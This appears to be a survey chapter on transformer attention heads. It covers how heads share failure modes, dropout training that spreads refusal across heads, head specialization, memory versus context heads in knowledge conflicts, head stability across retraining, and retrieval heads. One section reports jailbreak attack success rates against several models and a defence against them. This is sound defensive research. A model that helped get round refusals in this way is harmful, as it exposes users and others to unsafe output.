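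A trained model's weights are fixed, so when a head fails in normal use, the cause is usually the input or something the head learned in training. The other heads had the same training and read the same residual stream, so the better default assumption is that heads fail together. Independent failure better describes hardware faults or experiments that remove heads at random. But two heads that detect the same thing from different clues are less likely to fail together than two copies of one head, so variety among heads may improve reliability more than their number does.

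### What interchangeable heads can have in common

Induction heads can replace one another and still share a weakness. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures the copying benefit, which is how much a model's predictions improve when a block of random tokens is repeated. Judging by the weights of GPT-2 small, one earlier head, L4H11, is the strongest source of the information that the five clearest induction heads all use in their keys, so it looks like a single point of failure.

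However, removing L4H11 alone eliminated only 1.9% of the copying benefit. Removing 24 other heads with closely connected weights, none of them among the five, eliminated 13.5%. Removing L4H11 and those 24 heads together eliminated 72.9%, far more than the sum of the two separate losses. This is what we would expect if some of the heads can compensate for the loss of others.

The heads do depend on some of the same directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2-large, removing the five clearest induction heads hardly affected copying, but deleting two of the stream's 1,280 dimensions before every layer and before the final output eliminated 81.8% of the benefit. Deleting two random directions eliminated 0.1%. The two directions were chosen because many heads use them and they carry more information about position than about token identity. Their deletion did not affect only copying, since it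 also cut the typical probability of the right next token in ordinary text to about a quarter. But the results show that a model can tolerate losing several heads and still be vulnerable to losing information they all use.

### Training a model to refuse with half its heads missing

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to improve a model's reliability by spreading a function over its heads. They studied refusals of harmful requests, which had depended on relatively few heads in the four models they tested.

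They collected each model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of ordinary ones, then trained the model to reproduce those responses. Whenever it trained on a harmful instruction, they switched off each head in every layer with probability 0.5. They doubled the outputs of the remaining heads, which keeps the expected total the same. All heads stayed on for ordinary instructions. The training minimised

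$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\text{half}}(y \mid x)\bigr] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\text{all}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to instruction $x$, with about half or all of its heads on. The random choice of heads changes during training, so the model cannot rely on any particular head to refuse. This technique is a form of dropout. In use, every head is on.

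The researchers then tested the models with four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rates of harmful responses across the four, its MMLU score, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it refused.

| Model | Harmful responses, original | Harmful responses, after training | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
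|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 46.4% → 45.6% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 65.0% → 63.8% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.2% → 53.2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 69.9% → 70.0% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

The models refused harmless requests about as often as before, so they did not become safer by refusing everything. Across seven tests of general ability, the largest loss was 2.5 percentage points, for Llama-2 on a science exam.

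Refusals also came to depend less on a few heads. When the researchers removed heads from the trained models, harmful responses increased much more slowly than in the originals. It is unclear whether this is why the trained models resisted jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues compared them with the originals, not with models given the same extra training with all heads on, so extra practice at refusing could account for much of the improvement. They report that switching off fewer heads, with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3, could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of general ability. This shows that the dropout rate matters, but not how much dropout contributed to safety.

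Switching off heads at random during training prepares a model for independent failures, whereas a jailbreak is a misleading input that every head receives. Dropout could help if it led different heads to respond to different signs of harm, so that one prompt could not mislead them all. But a model could also withstand dropout by learning many copies of one detector, and a prompt that misled one copy would mislead the rest.

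### When spare heads add noise

Extra heads can also make a model worse. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, demonstrate this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The input is a sequence of $L$ tokens. One of them, at a random position, contains a signal mixed with noise, and the others are pure noise. The task is to output the token that contains the signal. Each of the $H$ heads looks for a particular direction, uses a softmax to turn its scores into weights, and averages the tokens with those weights. The model's output is the average over heads:

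$$\hat y = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_{h\ell}\, x_\ell$$

When the token vectors are very long, the expected error depends only on the attention weights:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\bar\alpha_{\text{signal}})^2 + \sum_{\ell\,\neq\,\text{signal}} \bar\alpha_\ell^2\right]$$

Here $\bar\alpha_\ell$ is the weight on token $\ell$ averaged over heads. Ideally, all the weight would be on the signal.

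Suppose the signal points in one direction on half of the inputs and in the opposite direction on the other half. Head A detects one direction and head B the other. On a five-token input where the signal points in A's direction, A puts all its weight on the signal token. B detects no signal, but its weights must still add up to one, so suppose it puts 0.25 on each of the four noise tokens. The average weights are then 0.5 on the signal and 0.125 on each noise token, and the error is 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² ≈ 0.31. Without B, the error on this input would be zero, but B is needed for the inputs on which the signal is reversed.

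Sagitova and colleagues prove that this problem persists whenever a set of signals and their opposites both occur with some fixed probability. No choice of head directions brings the error to zero with the standard softmax, even if the signal is very strong. Giving each head its own fixed strength does not solve the problem either, because the same head is useful on one input and useless on the next, so it must be able to reduce its output depending on the input.

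One modified softmax allows this by adding a term to the denominator:

$$\alpha_{h\ell} = \frac{v\,e^{s_{h\ell}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{\ell'} e^{s_{h\ell'}}}$$

Here $s_{h\ell}$ is the head's score for a token, $b_h$ sets how easily the head switches off, and $v$ rescales all heads. If none of a head's scores is high, the extra term dominates and all its weights shrink towards zero. In the example, B would then contribute almost nothing, and $v = 2$ would compensate for its missing contribution. Sagitova and colleagues prove that this version's error can approach zero as the signal grows stronger. They also propose a version that normalises all heads together, so that heads with higher scores count for more. This second version achieves the lowest possible error when there is a head for each possible signal. On a task that involved detecting handwritten digits, the standard softmax also made larger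 errors than either alternative.

In this simplified model, heads do harm when they contribute nothing useful and their output cannot be suppressed. Exact copies do no harm by themselves, since duplicating every head would leave the average unchanged. Real transformers can suppress an idle head's output with an attention sink, and their other components can filter out unhelpful information. The simplified model has only one attention layer, with no output matrices or residual stream.

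The result also depends on the task. Sagitova and colleagues contrast their result with analyses of in-context regression, in which a model infers a linear rule from examples in its prompt. In those analyses, redundant components are harmless in the mathematical limit. Whether spare heads do harm therefore depends on whether the model can suppress or use their output, which cannot be determined from the number of heads alone.

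### A theorem that favours equal heads

A theorem in Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, appears to support spreading work evenly. It concerns generalisation, meaning how well performance on the training data carries over to new examples from the same source. The theorem puts an upper limit on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random labels. Models that can fit anything have weaker guarantees on new data. For a model with $H$ heads and $n$ training examples, the limit is

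$$\text{complexity} \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{H\,(m^2 + s^2)}$$

where $C$ collects constants for the rest of the network and the size of the inputs. The theorem gives each head a number $a_h$, and $m$ and $s^2$ are the average and the variance of these numbers. The variance is zero when all the $a_h$ are equal, and Li and colleagues conclude that equal contributions from all heads support the best generalisation.

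But $a_h$ is the product of two caps, one on the size of the head's value matrix and one on the size of its combined query and key matrix, and does not measure the head's actual contribution. Two heads can have the same caps and attend to different things, and a head with large weights can contribute little if later layers don't use its output.

The conclusion also requires the average to stay fixed. The expression under the root equals $\sum_h a_h^2$, so shrinking any head lowers the limit.

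| Values of $a_h$ for four heads | Average | Square root in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Equal heads do better than the second arrangement, which has the same average. But removing two of the four equal heads gives the lowest value of all, so one could use the same formula to argue for fewer heads.

A second theorem in the paper gives a better guarantee when each head's output contains more information about the correct next token. Li and colleagues take this as a reason for heads to focus on the same thing. However, the formula measures the information in each head separately and adds the results. If two heads provide one bit each, the sum is two bits, even when both provide the same bit and so provide only one between them. So the guarantee does not favour heads that provide the same information over heads that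 provide different information.

Even a bound that measured the right quantity would not show whether using more heads makes a model more reliable, because it only limits how large the gap between training and test error can be. If the bounds were 0.5 for one model and 0.8 for another, the actual gaps could still be 0.3 and 0.1. These theorems also do not cover inputs unlike the training data or the loss of a head.

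### Whether larger models spread functions more widely

Larger models have more heads, so they might cope better when some are missing. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared two Pythia models, one with 14 million parameters and 24 heads, the other with 410 million parameters and 384 heads. They used pairs of phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", in which the first word indicates whether "lamb" means meat or an animal. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the shared word, then tested how well this distance predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings are. The share of the variation in the ratings that the distance explained ($R^2$) was 0.15 for the smaller model and 0.52 for the larger one.

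They then disabled heads that attended strongly from the ambiguous word to the clue, by zeroing the matrices that determine where a head attends. In the small model, this lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, averaged over saved copies from throughout training. In the larger model, the extra drop was only 0.001.

A factor of 30 overstates how much more redundant the larger model is. One head is about 4% of the small model's heads but 0.3% of the larger one's, a 16-fold difference. Rivière and Trott also disabled the small model's heads in layer 3 and took the score from layer 3, so no later layer could repair the damage before it was measured. In the larger model, they disabled heads in early layers and averaged the score over all layers. The loss was clearest in the first 12 layers and undetectable in the last layer, which has the best score. That could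 be self-repair, or the later layers may not have depended on those heads.

Several heads in the larger model also kept attending to the clue when Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb" or used a verb as the clue. In the small model, only one of the identified heads kept attending to the clue when the extra words were added, and none did so across all the changes. So the larger model may do better on varied inputs because its individual heads are more general, rather than because it has more of them. They tested attention on these altered sentences, but not how well the model distinguished the meanings.

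The effect of removing induction heads varies more between model families than size alone would explain. The next table shows how much of the copying benefit each removal eliminated in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, as a share of the total. The connected group consists of heads whose weights suggest they exchange information, and it contains most or all of the five clearest induction heads.

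| Model | Five clearest induction heads | Heads in connected group | Whole group | Same number of heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 4.7% | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 3.6% | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

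(A value above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated block even worse than the first one.)

In the GPT-2 models, the loss from removing five heads almost disappears as size increases. In the Pythia family, it falls only from 60.0% to 41.3%, although the larger model has seven times as many heads. None of these models can copy well without the wider group. The larger GPT-2 models can do without their most typical induction heads, but they still depend on a particular part of the network, which in GPT-2-medium is about an eighth of the heads.

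Bair and colleagues found instead that removing five heads usually lowered the scores of larger Llama and Qwen models by more points than those of smaller ones, although the trend was uneven. The results probably differ partly because the researchers chose heads differently. Bair and colleagues looked for the heads whose removal did the most damage, while in the two studies of Pythia and GPT-2 the heads were chosen mainly by their attention patterns. If a large model has many heads with the same pattern, the five clearest examples may not be the five that matter most to its performance, and removing them would make the model look more robust than it is.

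Copying a repeated token also differs from solving a school mathematics problem because it takes one step, which many heads can help with, while the problem takes several. Suppose a model must get five steps right to solve a problem, and removing some heads lowers its chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%. The share of problems it solves then falls from 95% to 59%, so a 9-point loss per step becomes a 36-point loss overall. But the number of steps cannot fully explain the difference, because removing the mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B also greatly reduced its score on short sums.

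More recent models still depend more on some heads than on others. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues distinguished heads that mostly preserve information they share with other heads from heads that combine information from several sources. They tested the models on mathematics problems and used much the same measure as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. Accuracy fell least when they removed the preserving heads first, more when they removed heads at random, and most when they removed the combining heads first. They report the same order in five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but their summary does not compare how much accuracy each model lost.

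To test whether size itself matters, researchers would need to take several models from one family, choose heads in the same way in each, and remove the same share of them. They would also need to record both accuracy and the probability of the right answer. A larger model could tolerate the random removal of heads better than a smaller one and still depend more on a few particular heads.

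## Whether a head keeps its role

If a model depends on a few heads, engineers could monitor those heads or adjust them when the model goes wrong. This works only if a head labelled on one set of prompts does the same job on others. If the label is meant to describe a kind of model and not just one copy of it, retraining from a different random initialisation should also produce a head with the same job.

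### Memory heads and context heads

Knowledge conflicts are a good test of such labels, because the prompt supports one answer and the model's memory from training supports another. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They kept only the countries whose capitals the model could name without the false sentence. Answering "Paris" then indicates that the model relied on memory, and answering "Rome" indicates that it relied on the prompt.

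Jin and colleagues first studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and GPT-J. For each head, they estimated how sensitive the model's loss was to the head's output, once with the memory answer as the target and once with the context answer. They then subtracted one estimate from the other. Some heads in the middle and later layers mattered much more for one answer than for the other. They named these memory heads and context heads, and suggested that the two kinds play mutually exclusive roles when memory and context conflict. The ranking cannot test that suggestion, because a head that matters equally for both answers scores about zero after the subtraction and appears on neither list.

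PH3, a method for controlling which source a model uses, scores heads by path patching. To find the heads that promote "Rome", it replaces each head's output with that head's output on a prompt that has a placeholder instead of "Rome". The head's score is the resulting change in how far the model favours "Rome" over "Paris".

A similar procedure finds the heads that promote "Paris". The experimenter then zeroes the heads that work against the preferred source, which is either the model's memory or the prompt. Averaged over eight models, this raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% when memory was preferred, and the share drawn from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8% when the prompt was preferred.

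Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but the heads also had some effect on other topics. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of memory answers to questions about continents rose from 30.9% to 90.5%. In GPT-2 XL, it rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for countries. Rewriting the false sentence about a capital as a short document made little difference in GPT-2 XL, where the method still raised the share to 93.3%.

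Another experiment by Jin and colleagues shows that a correct answer does not always come from memory. When the prompt gave both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the prompt instead of recalling it. They also warn that the heads they removed may have other functions, and they did not test what else the models lost.

### When the misleading text is longer

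Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether the labels hold when the false claim is more persuasive. Their simple conflicts contain one false sentence, such as "Lebron James plays the sport of tennis", and their coherent conflicts add several sentences about his tennis career. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma, a small model from Google, gave the true answer 78.1% of the time with no misleading text, 11.3% after one false sentence and 0.2% after a coherent paragraph.

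Li and colleagues used questions about capitals to find the four heads in Gemma whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in simple conflicts. They then removed the same heads in coherent conflicts. The table shows how each removal changed the probability of the two answers.

| Head removed | Simple: context answer | Simple: memory answer | Coherent: context answer | Coherent: memory answer |
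|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Removing L9H3 or L13H5 favoured the context answer in simple conflicts and the memory answer in coherent ones. Li and colleagues classify all four heads as context heads. Jin and colleagues' definition would make them memory heads, because removing them helped the context answer in simple conflicts. Whichever label is used, L9H3 and L13H5 switch roles between the two kinds of conflict.

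The heads may not have changed what they do as much as the table suggests. In a coherent conflict, the model strongly favours the context answer at the start, so almost any damage could move some probability away from it. Li and colleagues saw this when they removed the attention or feed-forward part of a whole layer. Nearly every removal made the memory answer less likely when there was no misleading text, but more likely when there was a coherent misleading paragraph. Still, removing L8H0 or L15H6 raised the context answer even in coherent conflicts, so the model's initial preference does not determine the direction of the effect for every head. Measuring the difference between the two answers' logits would make the conditions easier to compare.

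Removing more heads can also have a smaller effect than removing fewer, even when each head has an effect if removed alone. Li and colleagues used a small part of the data to rank heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memory answer in coherent conflicts, and tested the ranking on the rest. Removing the top head raised the probability from 0.03 to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. They had scored each head with the others intact, but removing earlier heads changes the input to later ones.

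Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head can serve both sources. Their two-layer model has one head per layer and must solve two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and copying a token from the prompt as an induction head does. They construct a second-layer head that attends both to the subject and to the token to copy. If a prompt contains both, the model gives the context answer when

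$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the memory answer when the right side is larger. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the token to copy and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it promotes the corresponding answers. With $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$ and both other values at 1, the two sides are 7.4 and 2.7, so the model copies. If $C_2$ rises to 2.5, the right side becomes 12.2 and the model recalls the fact. In the proof these numbers are fixed weights, but Li and colleagues expect them to vary with the input in real models. They also prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified version of the model.

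Transformers can develop separate components for memory and context during training. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups of components. In ordinary use, a misleading document comes with no such cue to indicate which source the model should use.

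### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE, for "Just Run Twice", to deal with both problems. It first looks for heads whose effect has the same direction in every kind of conflict:

1. Take four example questions, each with no misleading text, one false sentence and a coherent paragraph.
2. Strengthen each head separately by several factors, then weaken it by several factors, and record how the probability of the desired answer changes.
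3. Discard any head that lowers this probability overall in any of the three conditions.
4. Keep the five or ten best heads to strengthen and the same number to weaken.

To answer a new question, JuICE runs the model once without changes and stores the outputs of the chosen heads. It then runs the model again on the same prompt and adds a multiple of each stored output to what the head now produces:

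$$\text{new output} = \text{output in run 2} + \beta \times \text{output in run 1}$$

Here $\beta$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Li and colleagues choose its values on separate validation data.

The second run helps because it cancels out what a head did in the intact model but keeps the head's response to the intervention. Suppose an early head A feeds a later head B. While A works, B favours the context answer over the memory answer by 4 logits. Without A, B favours the memory answer by 1 logit. The rest of the model favours the context answer by 0.5 logits.

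| Intervention | Contribution of B | Lead of the context answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | 4.5 |
| Zero A | −1 | −0.5 |
| Zero A and B | 0 | 0.5 |
| JuICE with β = −1 for both | −1 − 4 = −5 | −4.5 |

Zeroing A alone produces the memory answer, but zeroing B as well brings back the context answer, because B starts to promote the memory answer once A is zeroed. JuICE keeps this new effect and also subtracts B's original contribution. Li and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in their two-layer model if copying strongly dominates.

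The next table gives the average accuracy on six kinds of fact when the goal is to ignore the misleading text. The single-run version uses the same selection of heads as JuICE but scales their outputs directly. PH3 used 200 examples to choose heads, and JuICE used four.

| Model and method | No misleading text | One false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
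| Gemma, PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma, single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3, unchanged | 78.7% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3, PH3 | 80.7% | 78.1% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3, single run | 80.2% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3, JuICE | 84.5% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

In Llama-3, PH3 works slightly better than the single-run version on simple conflicts but much worse on coherent ones. On coherent conflicts, JuICE beats the single-run version by about 21 points in Gemma and 11 in Llama-3. Rewording the prompts lowered JuICE's accuracy in Llama-3 to about 71% on both kinds of conflict, but the model scored less than 2% without JuICE.

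JuICE can also make a model rely more on the prompt, with mixed results. On questions about documents with altered facts, it raised Olmo's accuracy from 17.1% to 27.4%. A competing method that changes how the model chooses its next word reached 41.0%.

These results are evidence that some heads have a steady effect, since JuICE chose its heads using only questions about capitals and the same heads also worked for athletes, authors and companies. The method does not detect whether the model's memory or the prompt is right, so the user still has to decide which to trust.

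### Small changes to a prompt

The balance between memory and context can change with details unrelated to the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models from four families on simple conflicts between the two. Changing only the form of the question changed the share of answers from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. This largest change occurred in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of".

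Fouilhé and colleagues also placed unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. About 128 tokens of it raised the share of context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text lowered that share by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. A coherent passage supporting the false claim raised the probability of the context answer in all 31 models, by 0.01 to 0.57.

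Training after the initial phase had no consistent effect either. On average, it lowered the share of memory answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

A low share of memory answers can also mean that the model never knew the fact. Even without a conflict, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. Fouilhé and colleagues did not remove heads, so they cannot tell whether the heads changed roles or only changed in relative strength. Either way, an experiment with one form of prompt is weak evidence about what a model will do with another.

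Changing a prompt can also change which heads an experiment selects. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) searched for the heads that carry the effect of evidence in a prompt, with the evidence in different orders. The search selected a single head, L10H2, for the arrangement the paper labels "front", and twelve other heads for the one it labels "back". When the evidence alternated, the search selected L10H2 and two of those twelve. Each set was the same in all five repetitions, so random variation in the search does not explain the differences.

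However, different sets of heads can do the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models on copying tokens from earlier in a sequence, and used an automated method to find the connections between components that the task required. They ran 75 searches, varying how common the words were. Each resulting network of connections also worked on words from the other frequency groups, even though the networks looked specialised for word frequency. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the performance.

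The search removed connections one at a time, so a small difference in the data could determine which of two interchangeable connections it kept. A fair test of whether L10H2 and the other twelve heads have different roles would therefore measure how well each set works with the evidence in the other order.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) set a stricter standard for labelling what a head computes. If a head carries the instruction "add", copying its output into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add. Quirke tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using heads that the models needed for arithmetic, comparisons, dates and similar tasks.

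One promising case was L0H0 in a Qwen model, the first in a set of five heads whose removal harmed sums with clock times far more than other tasks. After removing it, Quirke repaired 82% of the damage by restoring its original output while the model read the prompt. Copying that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding increase was 1.34. The head therefore seems to carry general information from the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

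Quirke reported in detail on eight heads or groups of heads that a model needed while reading the prompt, and all eight failed this test. But the method can miss real effects. In a control with three small models trained on addition and subtraction, only one developed a compact signal that the method could use to override the instruction. Quirke's result therefore does not rule out heads that carry an instruction, but it does show that a head can pass the usual tests without the proposed label being right.

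A head's behaviour can also change in a regular way. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) studied models that pass the text through the same layers several times. In two of them, Ouro and LoopUS, the heads' attention patterns changed from one pass to the next, but in almost the same way for every prompt (correlations of 0.95 to 0.98). A label for a single pass, such as "copies on the second pass", could therefore be accurate even if no one label fits the head on every pass.

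### When two memories conflict

A model can also learn contradictory facts during training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) produced such conflicts by training four models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of them, the training data contained two biographies that disagreed, for example about which university the person had attended. Another 1,000 had consistent biographies. The researchers also trained the models on real-world facts and altered versions of them.

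For each question, the researchers listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two answers. They then used JuICE to strengthen the heads for the answer the model had not chosen, and counted how often the model switched to it. The last two columns show the results with all 30 heads and with the heads that appeared on both lists removed.

| Model and type of fact | Heads supporting one answer, average | Switched, all 30 heads | Switched, one-answer heads |
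|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, invented | 13.4 | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, real | 10.6 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, invented | 7.5 | 91.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, real | 5.0 | 57.3% | 73.2% |
| OPT-2.7B, invented | 13.9 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| OPT-2.7B, real | 7.1 | 68.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, invented | 7.3 | 83.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, real | 5.3 | 48.3% | 55.5% |

In every row, more than half of the 30 heads contributed strongly to both answers. The overlap was larger for real facts, which the models may have been trained on in many forms before the experiment. Excluding the shared heads usually made JuICE more effective, as expected if strengthening a shared head also strengthens the unwanted answer.

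These heads were specific to each question, so Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that handle conflicts in general. They took the heads that were on the lists for at least half of the invented people or real facts, and replaced their outputs with those from a copy of the model trained without the contradictions. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the outputs of 24 such heads changed the answer in 51.5% of the invented cases and 14.2% of the real ones, compared with 92.1% and 35.4% for 30 heads chosen separately for each question.

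Pham and colleagues conclude that models probably have no dedicated set of heads for resolving conflicts. They suggest that different parts of the model retrieve the competing facts and the stronger signal determines the answer. They acknowledge that their search was coarse and that a better one could find shared components. Heads selected for monitoring one fact may be of little use for monitoring the next.

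### Whether retraining produces the same heads

Training normally starts from random weights, so training the same design twice on the same data gives two different models. Head 3 in one may not correspond to head 3 in the other, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with all their weights does not change the model's output.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by where they attend. They trained 26 designs from scratch. Twenty-four were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 50 retrainings of each, and the other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with 5 retrainings of each. Their stability score compares a head $h$ in one copy with every head in the same layer of another copy:

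1. Run both copies on 100 prompts and record each head's table of attention weights, $A(p)$, for every prompt $p$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the tables of $h$ and each candidate head $g$, and average it over prompts. The similarity is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if they have no positive weights in the same places.
3. Keep the similarity of the best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other copies and average the results.

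With $N$ copies, the score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{g \in \text{copy } n} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\bigl(A_h(p), A_g(p)\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $n$ runs over the other copies. If the best matches for a head in three other copies have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its score is 0.7.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly but left the pattern largely unchanged. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers.

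Middle-layer heads were also the most distinct from other heads in their own layer. This could explain part of their low stability, because a distinct head has fewer chances of a good match than a head in a layer full of similar ones. Under this score, one head in the second copy can be the best match for several in the first.

Prompt length also affects the score. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to greater variety in how tokens interact. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token agree at only the first two positions, whatever the prompt's length. At the first position, both can attend only to that token itself, and at the second, the previous token is the first token. Their similarity is therefore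 2/5 = 0.4 for five tokens but 2/50 = 0.04 for fifty.

The training method affected how stable the heads were. Bali and colleagues trained half of the designs with Adam, a standard algorithm for updating weights, and half with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, separately from the update that reduces the loss. This separate shrinking, known as decoupled weight decay, clearly improved stability in the designs with 8 or 12 layers and in all those without feed-forward layers, but made little difference in shallow models that had feed-forward layers. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed, so two training methods can produce similar results on ordinary tests and still differ in how reproducible their heads are.

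One possible reason is that weight decay limits the growth of the query matrices. In all 18 designs with more than two layers, layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable, although the correlation between size and stability ranged from −0.96 to −0.03.

Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time from one copy of each design and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In deeper layers, removing a less stable head tended to do more harm than removing other heads in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, so this is only weak evidence that the heads a model most needs are the hardest to find again in another copy.

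The same type of head can form reliably across training runs, but in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in several Pythia models, each trained from different random starts. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, but their locations varied considerably. It may therefore be sound to generalise that models of this kind develop previous-token heads, even though the claim that the head is L3H2 applies to only one trained model.

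Two heads with similar attention patterns may have different functions. For example, both could attend from "it" to "the dog", but one could copy the information that the noun is singular while the other copies the information that it refers to an animal. Their attention patterns would have a similarity of 1 on that prompt, but removing each head would cause different errors. Heads in two copies of a model could also have the same function but a low similarity score, because they collect the same fact from different words.

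Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more similar across retrained copies than the attention patterns were, which suggests that different heads can produce similar overall results. They used a different similarity measure for the stream, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. A more direct test of function would be to remove the matched heads from every copy and check whether the same abilities get worse.

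## How heads contribute to hallucinated content

Attention heads mostly move information, so they rarely create false content by themselves. But they can contribute to a hallucinated answer by failing to retrieve a fact the model needs or by retrieving something misleading. Researchers have found examples of both, first in text-only models and later in models that also take images.

### Heads that copy from the context

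A model answering a question about a document often has to copy names and figures from it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces much of this copying to a small group of heads, which it calls retrieval heads.

They used a test known as needle in a haystack, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In one case, the needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head puts its largest attention weight on that same token inside the needle. The head's score is the share of the needle that it copies:

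$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens the head copies. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the length of the text and the position of the needle.

In the four model families tested, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold used to identify retrieval heads. Between 45% and 73% scored zero. Later training for long texts or for chat left the scores largely unchanged.

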